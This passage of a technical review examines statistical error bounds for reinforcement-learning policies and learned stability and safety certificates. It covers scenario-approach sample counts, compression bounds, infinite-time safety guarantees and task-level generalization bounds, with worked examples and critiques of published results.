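The number of solved tasks is more direct evidence, but there are few test tasks. If the unseen tasks were an i.i.d. sample, the zero-failure bound would apply to them as it does to runs. At 95% confidence, six successes in six tasks would support a success probability of at least 0.05^(1/6), or about 61%, and fifteen in fifteen would support at least about 82%. These bounds are one-sided. *Physical AI* uses a two-sided 95% interval to derive a lower limit of 83.2% from 20 successes in 20 trials. The same method would lower the 61%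 and 82% figures to about 54% and 78%.

The ten repetitions don't improve these bounds for new tasks, because they use the same six or fifteen tasks. It is also difficult to rank agents by their success counts with so few tasks. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy, at 5% significance and 80% power. A measure with finer gradations than "solved" or "not solved" could need fewer trials. But states from the same run are not independent trials, so a thousand states from fifteen runs carry much less information than a thousand separate tests.

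Even the figures of 61% and 82% don't apply here, because consecutive members of a sequence are not random draws. In each Reacher task, the pile is one box higher than in the last. An arm that can reach at most ten boxes high might solve every task up to that height and none after it, so a perfect score on the six test tasks would not show whether it could solve the seventh. If the testers instead drew fifteen tasks independently and uniformly from the next thousand, the bound would hold for a new draw from that thousand, but still not for later tasks in the family.

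### Locating failures and correcting the policy

Subramanian and colleagues give two reasons for using certificates instead of just counting solved tasks. Reliable counts require many test environments, and a failed task doesn't reveal which states or actions caused the failure. In his doctoral plan, Subramanian adds that the type of violation can indicate whether an agent makes poor progress within a task, transfers poorly to the next one or behaves unsafely.

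The experiments don't yet show that the certificate reduces the number of tests needed. Computing a violation rate requires running the agent on the unseen task, and a run that ends at the goal or in a crash already shows whether the agent succeeded. The certificate would save effort only if violation rates on a few tasks predicted success on many others, but the published comparison measures both on the same tasks.

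Diagnosis is a more promising use. If V falls steadily for eleven steps and then rises for ten, an engineer knows where to look first. This is useful even when some alarms are false, because someone can inspect the flagged states. For collisions, the warning may come late, since the loss also trains V to fall on the way to a crash. Subramanian and colleagues also have not tested whether the flagged states cause the failures, for example by changing the agent's actions there and rerunning the task.

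The paper lists two limitations of its method. It needs high-quality demonstrations, which may be hard to obtain in complex or poorly understood environments. It also assumes that the demonstrated tasks represent the wider range of tasks, so it is less suitable where tasks vary a lot or feedback is sparse. The second limitation is especially serious for an inductive family. The first five tasks represent the later ones only if nothing important changes further along the sequence, which is what the test is meant to check.

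Subramanian's planned learner–verifier loop would correct the rule GenRL uses to generate policies. This rule computes each parameter of the next policy as a polynomial in the corresponding parameter of the current one. With a single steering parameter, the rule might be "multiply by 0.9 and add 0.05", which turns 0.80 into 0.77 and then 0.743. If V showed violations in task 7, the learner would adjust the two numbers in the rule and try again. Subramanian also plans to study more flexible rules, because a polynomial may not capture abrupt changes in the required behaviour.

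*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the standard form of such a loop, in which the verifier searches the entire domain for counterexamples. Violations found on test runs can also serve as counterexamples, but finding none proves nothing about states that the runs didn't visit. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) proposes an intermediate check, in which a monitor verifies the certificate throughout a region ahead of the current state while the system runs. This ensures safety for a limited time.

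Using violations for training would also make them less useful as a test. A learner rewarded for a low violation rate could find policies that move towards the goal without reaching it, or that copy the demonstrator where a detour would be better. To measure generalization afterwards, the experimenters would need to count how often the policy reaches the goal on tasks that were not used for the corrections.

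## Learned certificates with error bounds for new trajectories

Subramanian and colleagues report violation rates but no bound on how often their certificates would fail on further runs. Such a bound is available when the samples are independent draws from one distribution, which usually means a single fixed task with a random start. The bound limits the probability that a learned certificate fails on the next draw, and it holds even though the certificate was fitted to the same samples.

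The zero-failure bound applies only to a certificate fixed before the test. A valid bound for a certificate V fitted to the data must account for the freedom in choosing V.

### The scenario approach

Suppose V is a polynomial with d adjustable coefficients. Requiring V to fall by at least c at each step of a run then gives a set of linear inequalities in those coefficients. Every possible run adds such a set, so there are infinitely many constraints. The scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi introduced in 2006 for controller design, keeps only the constraints from N randomly drawn runs, solves the resulting optimisation problem, and bounds the probability that the solution violates a constraint from a newly drawn run.

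The standard result applies to convex problems, where any mixture of two solutions that satisfy a constraint also satisfies it, as with linear inequalities. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, state it in a form equivalent to this: if

N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + d),

then with confidence 1 − δ, the solution violates a new constraint with probability at most ε. For ε = 0.01, δ = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, this requires 200·(13.8 + 10), or about 4,760 samples. A certificate fixed in advance would need only 1,375 samples without a violation, so fitting ten coefficients makes the test about three and a half times as expensive. Extra confidence is cheap: lowering δ to 10⁻¹² adds about 2,760 samples. Halving ε doubles the total. The number of state variables doesn't appear in the formula, although a polynomial of a given degree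 has more coefficients when there are more variables.

The simplest case has d = 1. Suppose a tester measures N braking distances and takes the largest, b, as the limit, so one measurement determines b and the others in effect test it. The risk is the probability that the next distance exceeds b. For this risk to be above ε, all N measurements must have fallen outside the longest fraction ε of possible distances. This happens with probability (1 − ε)^N, which is the zero-failure formula again.

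At most ten of the sampled constraints determine the solution of a convex problem with ten coefficients. If we compute V from only ten of the N samples, the other N − 10 have no influence on it. If the risk of this V is above ε, it therefore satisfies all their constraints with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N − 10). We don't know in advance which ten samples will matter, so we multiply this bound by the number of ways to choose ten from N. The product falls to 10⁻⁶ at about 8,930 samples. A finer argument that uses convexity gives an exact bound, which needs only about 3,260 samples. The formula above is a simplified and slightly more conservative version of that exact bound.

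### From most trajectories to stability everywhere

A neural network is not linear in its weights, so the convex result doesn't apply to it. *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (Boffi, Tu and colleagues, 2020) gives an early bound that covers smooth neural networks. The method records n trajectories from random starts of a system whose equations are unknown, then looks for a V that meets its condition along all of them with some margin γ. The probability that V violates the condition anywhere along a new trajectory is then at most a constant times k/(γ²n), up to logarithmic factors, where k is the number of parameters. The bound requires that the trajectories stay in a bounded region and that V and its gradient are bounded.

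This shows how fast the error shrinks, but the constant is unspecified, so the theorem gives no numerical bound for a particular V. Boffi and colleagues therefore measured the error on fresh trajectories. For a simulated four-legged robot that must stand steady after a push, a certificate trained on 50,000 trajectories failed on at most 1.11% of new ones at 99% confidence, where 1.11% is the median bound over 30 repetitions. When they held out the test trajectories from the same 50,000, the bound was 1.99%. For a system with six state variables and 4,000 training trajectories, it was 5.85%.

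An error of 1% still leaves a set of starts from which the certificate fails. Boffi and colleagues prove that this set can do only limited harm under three further assumptions:

- The starts are uniformly distributed over a region, so that ε is a share of its volume.
- The system is incrementally stable, meaning that trajectories which start close together stay close, within a limit that depends on their initial distance.
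- V is smooth and grows at least as fast as the squared distance from the target state.

The bad starts take up at most a share ε of the region, so they cannot contain a ball with a larger share. Let r be the radius of a ball with share exactly ε. Every bad start at least r from the region's edge then has a good start at a distance of r or barely more. The trajectories from these two starts stay close, so V nearly meets its condition on the bad one as well. Far from the target, V and its required fall are both large, so requiring a slightly slower fall allows for the error. V therefore falls along every trajectory that starts at least r from the edge, except at states in a ball around the target. This result depends on the bound ε, which holds only with confidence 1 − δ.

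However, the guarantee depends strongly on the number of state variables. If the region is a ball of radius 1 and ε is 1%, the excepted ball has a radius r of 0.1 with two state variables and 0.46 with six. Starts more than r from the edge make up 81% of the region in two dimensions but only 2.4% in six. Even under favourable assumptions, halving r takes 16 times as many trajectories in two dimensions and 4,096 times as many in six.

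The swerving car shows why incremental stability is needed. The car is not incrementally stable at 0.5, so good runs from nearby points give no information about the crash from exactly that point.

### Compression bounds

The counting argument for ten coefficients requires only that a few samples determine V and that V meets its conditions on all the others. Neither requires a convex problem. *Data-driven certificate synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2026) builds on this to obtain numerical bounds for neural networks. A subset of the runs is a compression set if the training algorithm returns the same V from the subset as from all N runs. If V fails on a new run, adding that run to the data would have changed V, and therefore the compression set. The probability of such a change is at most ε, which depends on N, δ and the size of the set. With 1,000 runs and 99.999% confidence, the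 paper's formula gives an ε of about 2.0% for a set of two runs, 3.6% for ten and 5.2% for twenty.

Their certificates apply to runs with a time limit. Suppose the limit is 100 steps, V is at most 0 at every permitted start, and V is above −1 everywhere outside the goal. If V falls by more than 0.01 per step until it reaches −1, the car must reach the goal by step 100. Because of the time limit, a car that circles forever counts as a failure.

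To keep the compression set small, the training algorithm adds a run only if V does worse on it than on the runs already in the set and the correction needed for that run conflicts with the current correction. If V still violates its conditions on some runs when training stops, the algorithm discards all the runs in the compression set and starts again on the remaining runs. Every discarded run still counts towards the size of the final set, so a difficult task leads to a weaker bound.

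Rickard and colleagues compare the result with simply checking whether each of the 1,000 runs succeeded. The figures are averages over five repetitions.

| Task | Risk bound with certificate | Risk bound from direct check | Time with certificate | Time for direct check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal, 2 state variables | 2.6% | 1.8% | 4.6 hours | 2.5 s |
| Avoid the unsafe set, 2 variables | 5.2% | 1.8% | 2.2 hours | 7 s |
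| Both, 2 variables | 3.7% | 1.8% | 5.6 hours | 7 s |
| Avoid the unsafe set, 8 variables | 1.9% | 1.8% | 0.27 s | 2.3 s |
| Avoid a larger unsafe set, 2 variables | 38.8% | 4.2% | 5.0 hours | 3.2 s |

The eight-variable task was easier than the two-variable ones, probably because its starting states and unsafe states are easy to separate. This supports the claim that the bound depends on a task's difficulty and not directly on its dimension. In the last task, about 1.1% of runs are unsafe, but the certificate's bound is 38.8%. By the formula, that bound corresponds to discarding about 300 runs out of 1,000, and most of the discarded runs must have been safe.

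In every row, the direct check gives a tighter bound on the risk than the certificate does. The zero-failure formula could tighten it further, to 1.1% for 1,000 clean runs at this confidence, the figure in an earlier version of the paper, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*. The certificate's bound is looser because bounding V's failures is harder than bounding failed runs. Any run on which V meets its conditions must succeed, but a run can also succeed when V fails on it. The direct check also avoids a weakness in the training, which tests the required levels of V only on a fixed, dense set of points, while the theorem assumes they hold everywhere.

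Learning a certificate is therefore a lot of unnecessary work if the aim is only to bound the failure rate. Rickard and colleagues value the certificate for other reasons, mainly as a starting point for designing controllers, which they leave to future work.

Rickard and colleagues also compare their method with an earlier one that uses Lipschitz constants to extend the conditions from sampled states to all others. For a motor with two state variables, the earlier method needed 257,149 samples to conclude, with 99% confidence, that the motor is always safe. Theirs needed 1,000 runs and 1.4 seconds to conclude, with the same confidence, that at most 1% of runs are unsafe. This is a weaker claim, although they describe the reduction in sampling as a saving. For a system with four variables, even 10¹⁹ samples would have given no useful confidence in the stronger claim.

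None of these bounds gives the certificates for inductive task families a useful guarantee. With one demonstration on each of five tasks, even a V fixed in advance would have a risk bound of 45% at 95% confidence, and a fitted V would have a higher one. The bounds also require random draws of the policy's own runs, which the demonstrations are not.

### Conditions on the whole domain or on samples

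In the whole-domain training that Kong and colleagues use, described earlier, a loss of zero proves the certificate valid. They also offer a sampled method for the same kind of system. They first train a network in the usual way, then fix every layer except the last. V is linear in the last layer's weights, so the conditions at N sampled states form a linear program and the scenario approach applies.

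This last adjustment is essential. When they kept the pre-trained network unchanged, at least one sampled state violated a condition in every case.

The table gives average times for a pendulum and for a family of test systems whose noise grows with the state. The sampled method used a million states and has a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹.

| System | Whole domain: time | Whole domain: cells | Sampled: time | Sampled: ε |
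|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 variables | 423 s | 9,227 | 30 s | 0.0056% |
| Test system, 3 variables | 640 s | 7,319 | 93 s | 0.013% |
| Test system, 4 variables | 4,241 s | 61,228 | 31 s | 0.0056% |
| Test system, 5 variables | 114,282 s | 342,208 | 31 s | 0.0056% |
| Test system, 10 variables | not run | not run | 94 s | 0.013% |

The values of ε are lower than the simple formula gives but agree with the exact bound. They depend on the size of the last layer, which is why the five-variable system has a smaller ε than the three-variable one.

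For each system it completed, the whole-domain method proved that the controller reaches the goal safely with probability at least 95%. The sampled method gives probabilities of 99.7% and higher, but these aren't comparable because they hold only if V also meets its conditions at states the samples may have missed. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this requirement and note that V may violate the conditions on a set of measure up to ε.

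The meaning of ε also depends on how the states are sampled, so "at most 0.013%" does not mean at most 0.013% of the volume. Kong and colleagues drew 10% of the states from the starting set, 10% from the goal, 10% from the unsafe set and 70% from everywhere else. They had good reason not to sample uniformly, because a million uniform draws would almost certainly miss the starting set in the ten-variable system. That set is a cube with sides of 10 inside a cube with sides of 200, about one part in 10¹³ of the volume.

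### Why sampling states differs from sampling trajectories

Every run can fail even when only a small set of states violates the decrease condition. Suppose a car starts somewhere in the left 40% of a square with sides of length 1 and drives toward a goal at the right edge, moving 0.005 per step. In a vertical strip between 0.50 and 0.51, the policy brakes and the car stops forever. Let V be the remaining distance to the goal. V falls by 0.005 per step everywhere outside the strip, so a state drawn uniformly from the square violates the decrease condition with probability 1%. But every run must enter the strip before it can reach the goal, so the probability of success is zero.

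A 1% bound on violating states therefore holds here but gives no information about success. Lowering ε doesn't help, because it only makes the permitted strip thinner, and a car that moves continuously cannot jump over a strip, however thin. Sampling whole runs reveals the failure on the first run, provided that unfinished runs count as failures.

Bounding the probability that a run meets a violation requires knowing how often runs visit the violating set. A policy steers the car along particular routes, and the states on those routes can be far more common in runs than in the sample. If the car's position at each step had the same distribution as the sampled states, the probability of meeting a violation within 200 steps would be at most 200·ε, and keeping this bound to 1% would require ε = 0.005%.

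The same issue affects the one-step guarantee of Wu, Wagner and colleagues, who assume that both the dynamics and the noise are unknown. With confidence 1 − δ, at least a share 1 − α₁ of the safe states each lead to another safe state with probability at least 1 − α₂. They propose applying this guarantee again at each step while the system runs, and acknowledge that doing so does not guarantee the safety of every trajectory. The proposal assumes that the current state is probably one of these states because they make up a large share of the volume. In the strip example, every run eventually reaches a state that is not one of them.

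A bound obtained by sampling trajectories holds only for the recorded length. Long runs take a lot of time or computation, and each run counts as a single draw however many steps it contains.

### Safety forever from finitely many samples

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, derive a bound on permanent safety from finitely many samples, although no finite recording can confirm such safety. They sample the random disturbances that act on the system, rather than states or runs. They assume that the next state is f(x, ω), where x is the current state, f is a known continuous function and ω is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The disturbances are independent draws from an unknown distribution on a known, closed and bounded set D.

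A robust invariant set S is a set of safe states from which every disturbance in D leads back into S. In the earlier lane-keeping example, the policy halves the car's distance to the centre, and the noise adds at most 0.1. From a distance of up to 0.2, the next distance is at most 0.5·0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the car never leaves this band. Finding S requires only f and D, not samples or the distribution of the disturbances. Inside S the guarantee is proved, with no ε or δ. Wu, Ong and Xue state it as safety with probability one, but it is a sure guarantee, since it holds for every permitted sequence of disturbances.

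Outside S, the statistical part of the method uses a function h that is at most zero outside the safe set and grows by a factor γ > 1 at every step until the run enters S. If h is at least 0.5 at the start, never exceeds 1 outside S, and grows by 10% per step, the run must enter S within eight steps, because 0.5·1.1⁸ is more than 1. Requiring this growth for every disturbance in D would often be too strict, so the method requires it only for the sampled disturbances and applies the scenario approach.

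Each sampled disturbance imposes the growth condition at all states outside S at once, which is possible because f is known. For systems described by polynomials, they do this with sum-of-squares programming. With confidence 1 − δ, a new disturbance then breaks the condition with probability at most ε, whatever the current state. There is no room for a small region of bad states on the way to S, as in the strip example. If K steps are enough to reach S, the probability of staying safe forever is at least

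(1 − ε)^K.

With ε = 0.01 and K = 8, the bound is 92.3%. The per-step risk ε stops accumulating once the run is in S. A bound that accumulated risk at every step would tend to zero as the run got longer. At ε = 0.03, it would be below 5% after 100 steps.

Wu, Ong and Xue also assume that the distribution has full support, so that disturbances close to any point of D have positive probability. They use this to prove that a robust invariant set exists whenever the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some initial state. The proof considers the set of states where this probability is highest. From any state in this set, the average of the probability over next states equals the maximum, and no next state can exceed the maximum, so the next state is also in the set with probability one. No disturbance in D can lead out of the set, because continuity of f would make all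 sufficiently similar disturbances lead out too, and by full support these have positive probability.

So if no such S exists, every start has probability zero of staying safe forever, and no method could have certified anything. The safety bounds don't depend on full support. If the real disturbances covered only part of D, the search for S might fail on a safe system, but any S it found would still be valid. The dangerous error is making D too small, because a single disturbance outside it can push the system out of S, as can an error in f.

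**What the samples add.** In one example, the safe set is a disc of radius 1, and a disturbance ω between −1 and 1 changes the distance r from the centre to |0.5 + (0.4 + r²)·ω|·r. In the worst case, ω = 1, the distance doesn't grow as long as r² is at most 0.1, so the largest robust invariant set is a disc with 10% of the safe set's area. Requiring the growth of h for every ω did not give a larger set. But large disturbances are very rare in this example. A state at the edge of the safe disc leaves it in one step only if ω exceeds 0.357, which is about five standard deviations.

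Wu, Ong and Xue extend the certified region to 86.9% of the disc by sampling disturbances, with ε = 0.03 and 99.9% confidence. Within this region, the guaranteed probability falls from 97% where one step is enough to reach S to 86% for five steps and 63% for fifteen. The true probabilities are probably much higher, since the method counts a 3% risk for every step.

On all nine test systems, the sampled method certified a larger region than either worst-case method, even when safety had to hold with at least 80% probability. The gain depends heavily on the required probability. In a system with six state variables, the robust invariant set fills 6.5% of the safe set, while the region certified at 80% fills 19.1% and the one certified at 50% fills 72.5%.

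## Statistical bounds for a new task

Error bounds for learned certificates usually cover new runs of a single fixed task. To cover new tasks too, Schnitzer and colleagues draw tasks at random, run the policy several times on each, and bound the probability that the next task drawn is too hard for the policy. Their method works for any policy, however it was trained, and the tasks may differ in their dynamics, goals and rewards.

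### Two layers of uncertainty

In their introductory example, an agent must take five steps to the right to reach a goal. At each step it slips with probability p, which ends the run, so it succeeds with probability (1 − p)⁵. Each value of p is a separate task, and p follows a distribution that the tester doesn't know. If the required success probability is B = 0.9, the policy meets it on every task with p below about 2.1%. The quantity of interest is the probability that a new task's p exceeds this threshold.

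A finite number of tasks gives the tester only limited information about the distribution of the success probability p. The tester also can't see p for each sampled task and has to estimate it from a finite number of runs.

For the second layer, Schnitzer and colleagues compute a lower bound on the policy's performance in each sampled task. This bound may be too high with probability at most β. When a run either succeeds or fails, they use the Clopper–Pearson bound. After s successes in m runs, it is the success probability at which s or more successes would occur with probability exactly β. If all m runs succeed, this gives

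β^(1/m),

which is the zero-failure bound again, stated for successes. With β = 10⁻⁴ and 1,000 clean runs, the lower bound is 0.9908.

A task can meet the requirement and still fail this test. At p = 2% the true success probability is 0.904, so the task meets B = 0.9. But 904 successes in 1,000 runs give a lower bound of about 0.865, and raising the bound above 0.9 would take roughly 80,000 runs. Tasks near the threshold therefore usually count as failures, which makes the final guarantee more conservative but still valid.

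Some tasks have a numerical score instead of success or failure. If the score of each run lies between 0 and 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only this range, puts the lower bound 68 points below the average of 1,000 runs. An empirical Bernstein bound also uses the observed variation between runs. With a standard deviation of 50, it lies only about 30 points below the average. With 100 runs and the same standard deviation, Hoeffding's bound is tighter, at about 215 points below the average compared with 256 for Bernstein. Schnitzer and colleagues found in their experiments that the Bernstein bound tends to be the tightest when there are many runs per task.

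### From the sampled tasks to the next one

Suppose the tester draws n tasks independently, and k of them have a lower bound below B. The other n − k tasks pass. The main result of Schnitzer and colleagues, their Theorem 5.1, bounds the probability that a new task has a true performance below B. With confidence 1 − δ, this probability is at most ε, where ε solves

Pr[Bin(n − k, 1 − β) ≥ K] − (1 − δ/(n + 1)) = Pr[Bin(n, ε) ≤ n − K].

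Here Bin(n, q) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability q, and K is a whole number between 0 and n − k.

K is the number of passing tasks whose lower bounds have to be correct. If at least K of these bounds are correct, at least K tasks really meet the requirement, so at most n − K of the sampled tasks fall short. The right side is the probability of drawing at most n − K tasks that fall short when the true risk is ε. The left side is the permitted error probability, δ/(n + 1), minus the probability that fewer than K of these bounds are correct.

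Requiring every bound to be correct would be too strict. With 200 tasks and β = 10⁻⁴, the probability that at least one bound is wrong can be as high as 2%, which exceeds a total allowed error probability of 1%. A smaller K allows a few bounds to be wrong but raises ε. The tester may try every K and keep the best result, because the theorem divides δ by n + 1, the number of possible values of K.

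For example, let n = 200 tasks, β = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 0.01, and suppose every task passes, so k = 0. The error budget for each K is 0.01/201, or about 0.0050%.

| K | Wrong bounds tolerated | Probability of more wrong bounds | Resulting ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 1.98% | no solution |
| 199 | 1 | 0.020% | no solution |
| 198 | 2 | 0.00013% | 7.1% |
| 197 | 3 | below 0.000001% | 8.1% |

K = 198 is the best choice and gives ε ≈ 0.0715. With 99% confidence, the policy therefore meets the requirement on a new task with probability at least 92.8%. (The paper's appendix gives a looser condition for a solution to exist, which K = 199 meets, but the equation itself has no solution there.)

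If the tester knew the exact performance on each of the 200 tasks, the zero-failure bound would give ε = 1 − 0.01^(1/200), or about 2.3%. Dividing δ among the 201 values of K raises this to 4.8%, and allowing for two wrong bounds accounts for the rest of the increase.

More runs per task can help tasks pass the threshold, but they don't reduce the 7.1%. Once all tasks pass, only more tasks or different confidence parameters can lower ε.

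### A shorter argument with a tighter bound

Most of this extra cost is avoidable when the tester fixes B in advance, as the theorem requires. Let r be the true probability that a new task falls short of B. Such a task passes the test only if its lower bound is wrong, which happens with probability at most β. Each sampled task therefore fails the test with probability at least r(1 − β), and all n tasks pass with probability at most

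(1 − r(1 − β))^n.

Setting this equal to δ and solving for r gives

ε = (1 − δ^(1/n))/(1 − β).

In the example, this is 2.28%, almost the same as with exact knowledge of each task. If k tasks fail the test, the tester can compute a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate and divide it by 1 − β.

| Tasks, all passing | ε from Theorem 5.1 | ε from the shorter argument |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20.1% | 8.8% |
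| 100 | 11.8% | 4.5% |
| 200 | 7.1% | 2.3% |

With the shorter argument, β can also be much larger, so each task needs fewer runs. At β = 0.05, ε rises only to 2.4% for 200 tasks, and 29 clean runs are enough to show that a task meets B = 0.9, compared with 88 at β = 10⁻⁴.

It also avoids a doubtful step in the published proof, which discards the k failing tasks and treats each remaining bound as correct with probability at least 1 − β. But a bound that is too high is more likely to be kept. If a task's true performance is just below B, its bound is kept only if it reaches B, and any such bound is wrong. This problem doesn't affect the example with 200 tasks, because no task is discarded there.

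### Why the method can't certify success with probability one

Suppose B = 1, so that a task meets the requirement only if the policy succeeds on it with probability one. After m successes in m runs, the lower bound on the success probability is β^(1/m), which is below 1 for every finite m. After 1,000 successes in 1,000 runs it is 0.9908, so the task still counts as failing. The same is true of every other task, so k = n and the theorem gives only the trivial bound ε = 1.

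Thresholds just below 1 are possible but require many runs. With β = 10⁻⁴, each task needs 9,206 clean runs for B = 0.999 and about 9.2 million for B = 0.999999.

A better formula could not fix this, because clean runs alone never rule out rare failures, as the example of the closed gate showed.

Even when B is below 1, the guarantee allows the policy to fail every run on some tasks. With B = 0.99 and ε = 7.1%, this could happen on 7.1% of tasks.

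### The experiments

For the slip example, Schnitzer and colleagues drew 250 tasks and ran the policy 1,000 times on each. They computed the bound at 99% confidence for every threshold B and compared it with the true probability, which they could calculate because they had chosen the distribution of p. The bound stayed below the true curve and followed it closely.

They then tested four larger environments, with β = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 0.01 throughout:

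| Environment | What varies between tasks | Performance measure | Tasks × runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeWorld, a grid with two slippery bridges | slip probability of each bridge | success probability | 200 × 1,000 |
| Cheetah, a simulated running robot | mass and body size | total reward, 0 to 1,000 | 50 × 100, 100 × 300, 200 × 1,000 |
| Walker, a simulated walking robot | mass and body size | total reward, 0 to 1,000 | 50 × 100, 100 × 300, 200 × 1,000 |
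| Zones, navigation between coloured areas | which areas to reach and avoid, in what order | success probability | 50 × 100, 100 × 300, 200 × 1,000 |

In BridgeWorld, they compared two fixed policies. One always takes the left bridge, where the slip probability is between 20% and 30%. The other takes a longer route over the right bridge, where the probability is between 0% and 20%. The certificates correctly ranked the second policy as safer. For the other environments, they trained policies with PPO, and the policy for Zones received each task as a formula in linear temporal logic.

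To check the results, they estimated the true curves from 10 million trajectories per environment, at least fifty times as many as any certificate used. They repeated the sampling of tasks and runs ten times for each setting. The certified values were valid in every environment. They report that these values closely tracked the estimates, especially where the policy met the threshold on nearly every task. Computing a certificate took less than 0.02 seconds on average.

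These checks support the claim that the bounds are useful as well as valid, though how tight they can be depends on the number of tasks. With the chosen confidence parameters, bounds from 50 tasks cannot certify that more than 79.9% of new tasks meet a threshold, even when the policy is perfect. With 200 tasks the limit is 92.8%. These limits do not depend on the number of state variables, which is an advantage for robots such as Cheetah and Walker.

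### Two earlier approaches

*High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) presented learning algorithms with probabilistic guarantees for new environments drawn from the same distribution as the training environments. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, the paper's analysis assumes that the performance on each sampled environment is known exactly. In the slip example, this would mean knowing p. With a real robot, or a simulator too complex to solve by calculation, the tester can only estimate performance from runs. Treating an estimate from a few runs as exact can make a guarantee false. For instance, a policy that succeeds with probability 0.8 has about an 11% chance of completing ten runs without failure and appearing perfect.

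*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) had already combined the two layers for environments with finitely many states. The paper assumes that the tester knows which transitions are possible and that only their probabilities vary between tasks. One of its examples is a drone flying in different winds.

For each sampled task, the method estimates every transition probability from runs and puts an interval around it. A standard algorithm then finds the policy's worst performance over all probabilities within the intervals. For the result to hold with confidence 1 − γ, every interval must contain the true probability, so the method divides γ equally among the unknown transitions. The drone model has 4,096 states and 86,912 transitions. If all of these transitions were unknown, γ = 10⁻⁴ would leave each interval an error probability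 of about one in a billion, which would make the intervals wider. Known relations between transitions reduce this problem. For example, if the same wind affects several transitions equally, the method can pool their data.

The experiments used 600 sampled tasks for most of the six benchmarks, half to train the policy and half to certify it, with up to a million trajectories per task. For the drone, the method certified a success probability of at least 0.7100, and the lowest true value on any sampled task was 0.7110. The method bounded the risk that a new task falls below the certified level at 2.7%, and 0.3% of 1,000 fresh tasks fell below it. Across all six benchmarks, this measured rate was between 0.2% and 0.5%.

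The 2.7% bound is higher than the average risk of about 0.3% because it must hold with 99% confidence, including for unlucky samples in which even the worst task happened to be fairly easy. The certified level is slightly below the worst of the 300 sampled tasks. A new task is as likely as any of these to be the worst of all 301, so the risk is about 1/301, or 0.33%, on average.

A tester can also certify a higher level by ignoring a few of the worst tasks. Ignoring five of the 300 raises the risk bound to 5.2%, and ignoring ten raises it to 7.5%. For the drone, the measured risks were 2.3% and 5.7%, respectively.

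Schnitzer, Abate and Parker noted that goals could also vary between tasks, and that their theorem works with any lower bound on a task's performance that holds with a known confidence. The 2026 method uses such bounds, computing them directly from runs instead of from an interval model, so it does not need a finite, known structure. On BridgeWorld, with the same number of tasks and runs, the new bounds were consistently tighter than the interval bounds. On a larger version of the grid, the interval bounds became much looser, while the new ones hardly changed.

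The interval model still has two advantages. It can certify permanent safety, because its analysis covers the whole environment rather than only the beginning of an endless run. It can also return a success probability of exactly one, because in a finite environment, whether success has probability one depends only on which transitions exist, and the method assumes these are known.

### The next task and the next run

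The theorem bounds the probability that a new task has good average performance. A different question is whether the first run on a new task will succeed. Two policies can give the same answer to this second question and still differ greatly:

- Policy 1 always fails on 5% of tasks and always succeeds on the rest.
- Policy 2 fails in 5% of runs on every task.

Policy 1 and Policy 2 each have a 95% chance of succeeding on the first run of a new task. But at B = 0.99, Policy 1 meets the requirement on 95% of tasks, while Policy 2 meets it on none. At B = 0.9, Policy 2 meets it on all tasks.

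Schnitzer and colleagues suggest the task-level bound for a robot that will work in the same new warehouse for a long time, where an occasional failure matters less than overall output. The bound on the next run is more appropriate for a single medical decision, where one failure may be unacceptable.

The simplest way to bound the success of the next run is to draw new tasks and run the policy once on each. The task-run pairs are i.i.d., so the zero-failure bound applies. If all 200 runs on 200 tasks succeed, the next run on a new task succeeds with probability at least 97.7%, at 99% confidence. The task-level result for B = 0.99 gives a weaker bound of 0.928 × 0.99, or about 91.9%, although it uses a thousand times as many runs. However, it also establishes that most tasks are individually reliable, which can't be inferred from a single run per task.

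If the tester wrongly treated all 200,000 runs as independent, the zero-failure formula would put the risk below 0.0023%. Suppose the policy always fails on 1% of tasks and always succeeds on the rest. A sample of 200 tasks contains none of the failing tasks with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, and all 200,000 runs then succeed. The tester would therefore report a false bound 13% of the time while claiming an error rate of 1%.

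Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that a guarantee for the next run can use only one run per task, which is true of the standard bounds applied to individual runs but not of all methods. For example, the success rates measured on separately drawn tasks are independent, so a bound on their average can use all the data. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) extends conformal prediction, which computes ranges that contain a new observation with a chosen probability, to data with repeated measurements in each group. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) surveys several such methods, including some for a new observation from a group that isn't in the data. These methods apply to the next run on a new task if we treat each task as a group and each run as an observation. Additional runs still can't make up for too few tasks, because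 they give no information about the kinds of task that the sample missed.

### Which tasks count as new

The guarantee depends on how the tasks were chosen. One condition, as with the zero-failure bound, is that the policy must be fixed before the test, which is why Schnitzer, Abate and Parker certify on tasks that they didn't use for training. They mention the limited number of training tasks in their lay summary, but the theorem treats the policy as given.

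Second, the new task must come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. Suppose all the sampled tasks in the slip example have p = 2%, for a success probability of 0.904. If the floor is slightly wetter where the agent is deployed, so that p is 2.2%, the success probability falls to 0.895. At B = 0.9, this change of 0.2 percentage points reduces the share of tasks that meet the requirement from 100% to zero. The theorem is still correct for the original distribution, but it doesn't cover the new tasks because they come from a different one.

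A tester who can bound the shift between sampling and deployment can still derive a guarantee. If every set of tasks is at most t more probable in deployment than in sampling, the risk on a new task is at most ε + t. With ε = 7.1% and t = 10%, the bound is 17.1%. But t depends on the tasks met in deployment, so the tester can't determine it from the sampled tasks. In the example with the wetter floor, t is 100%, which makes the bound useless.

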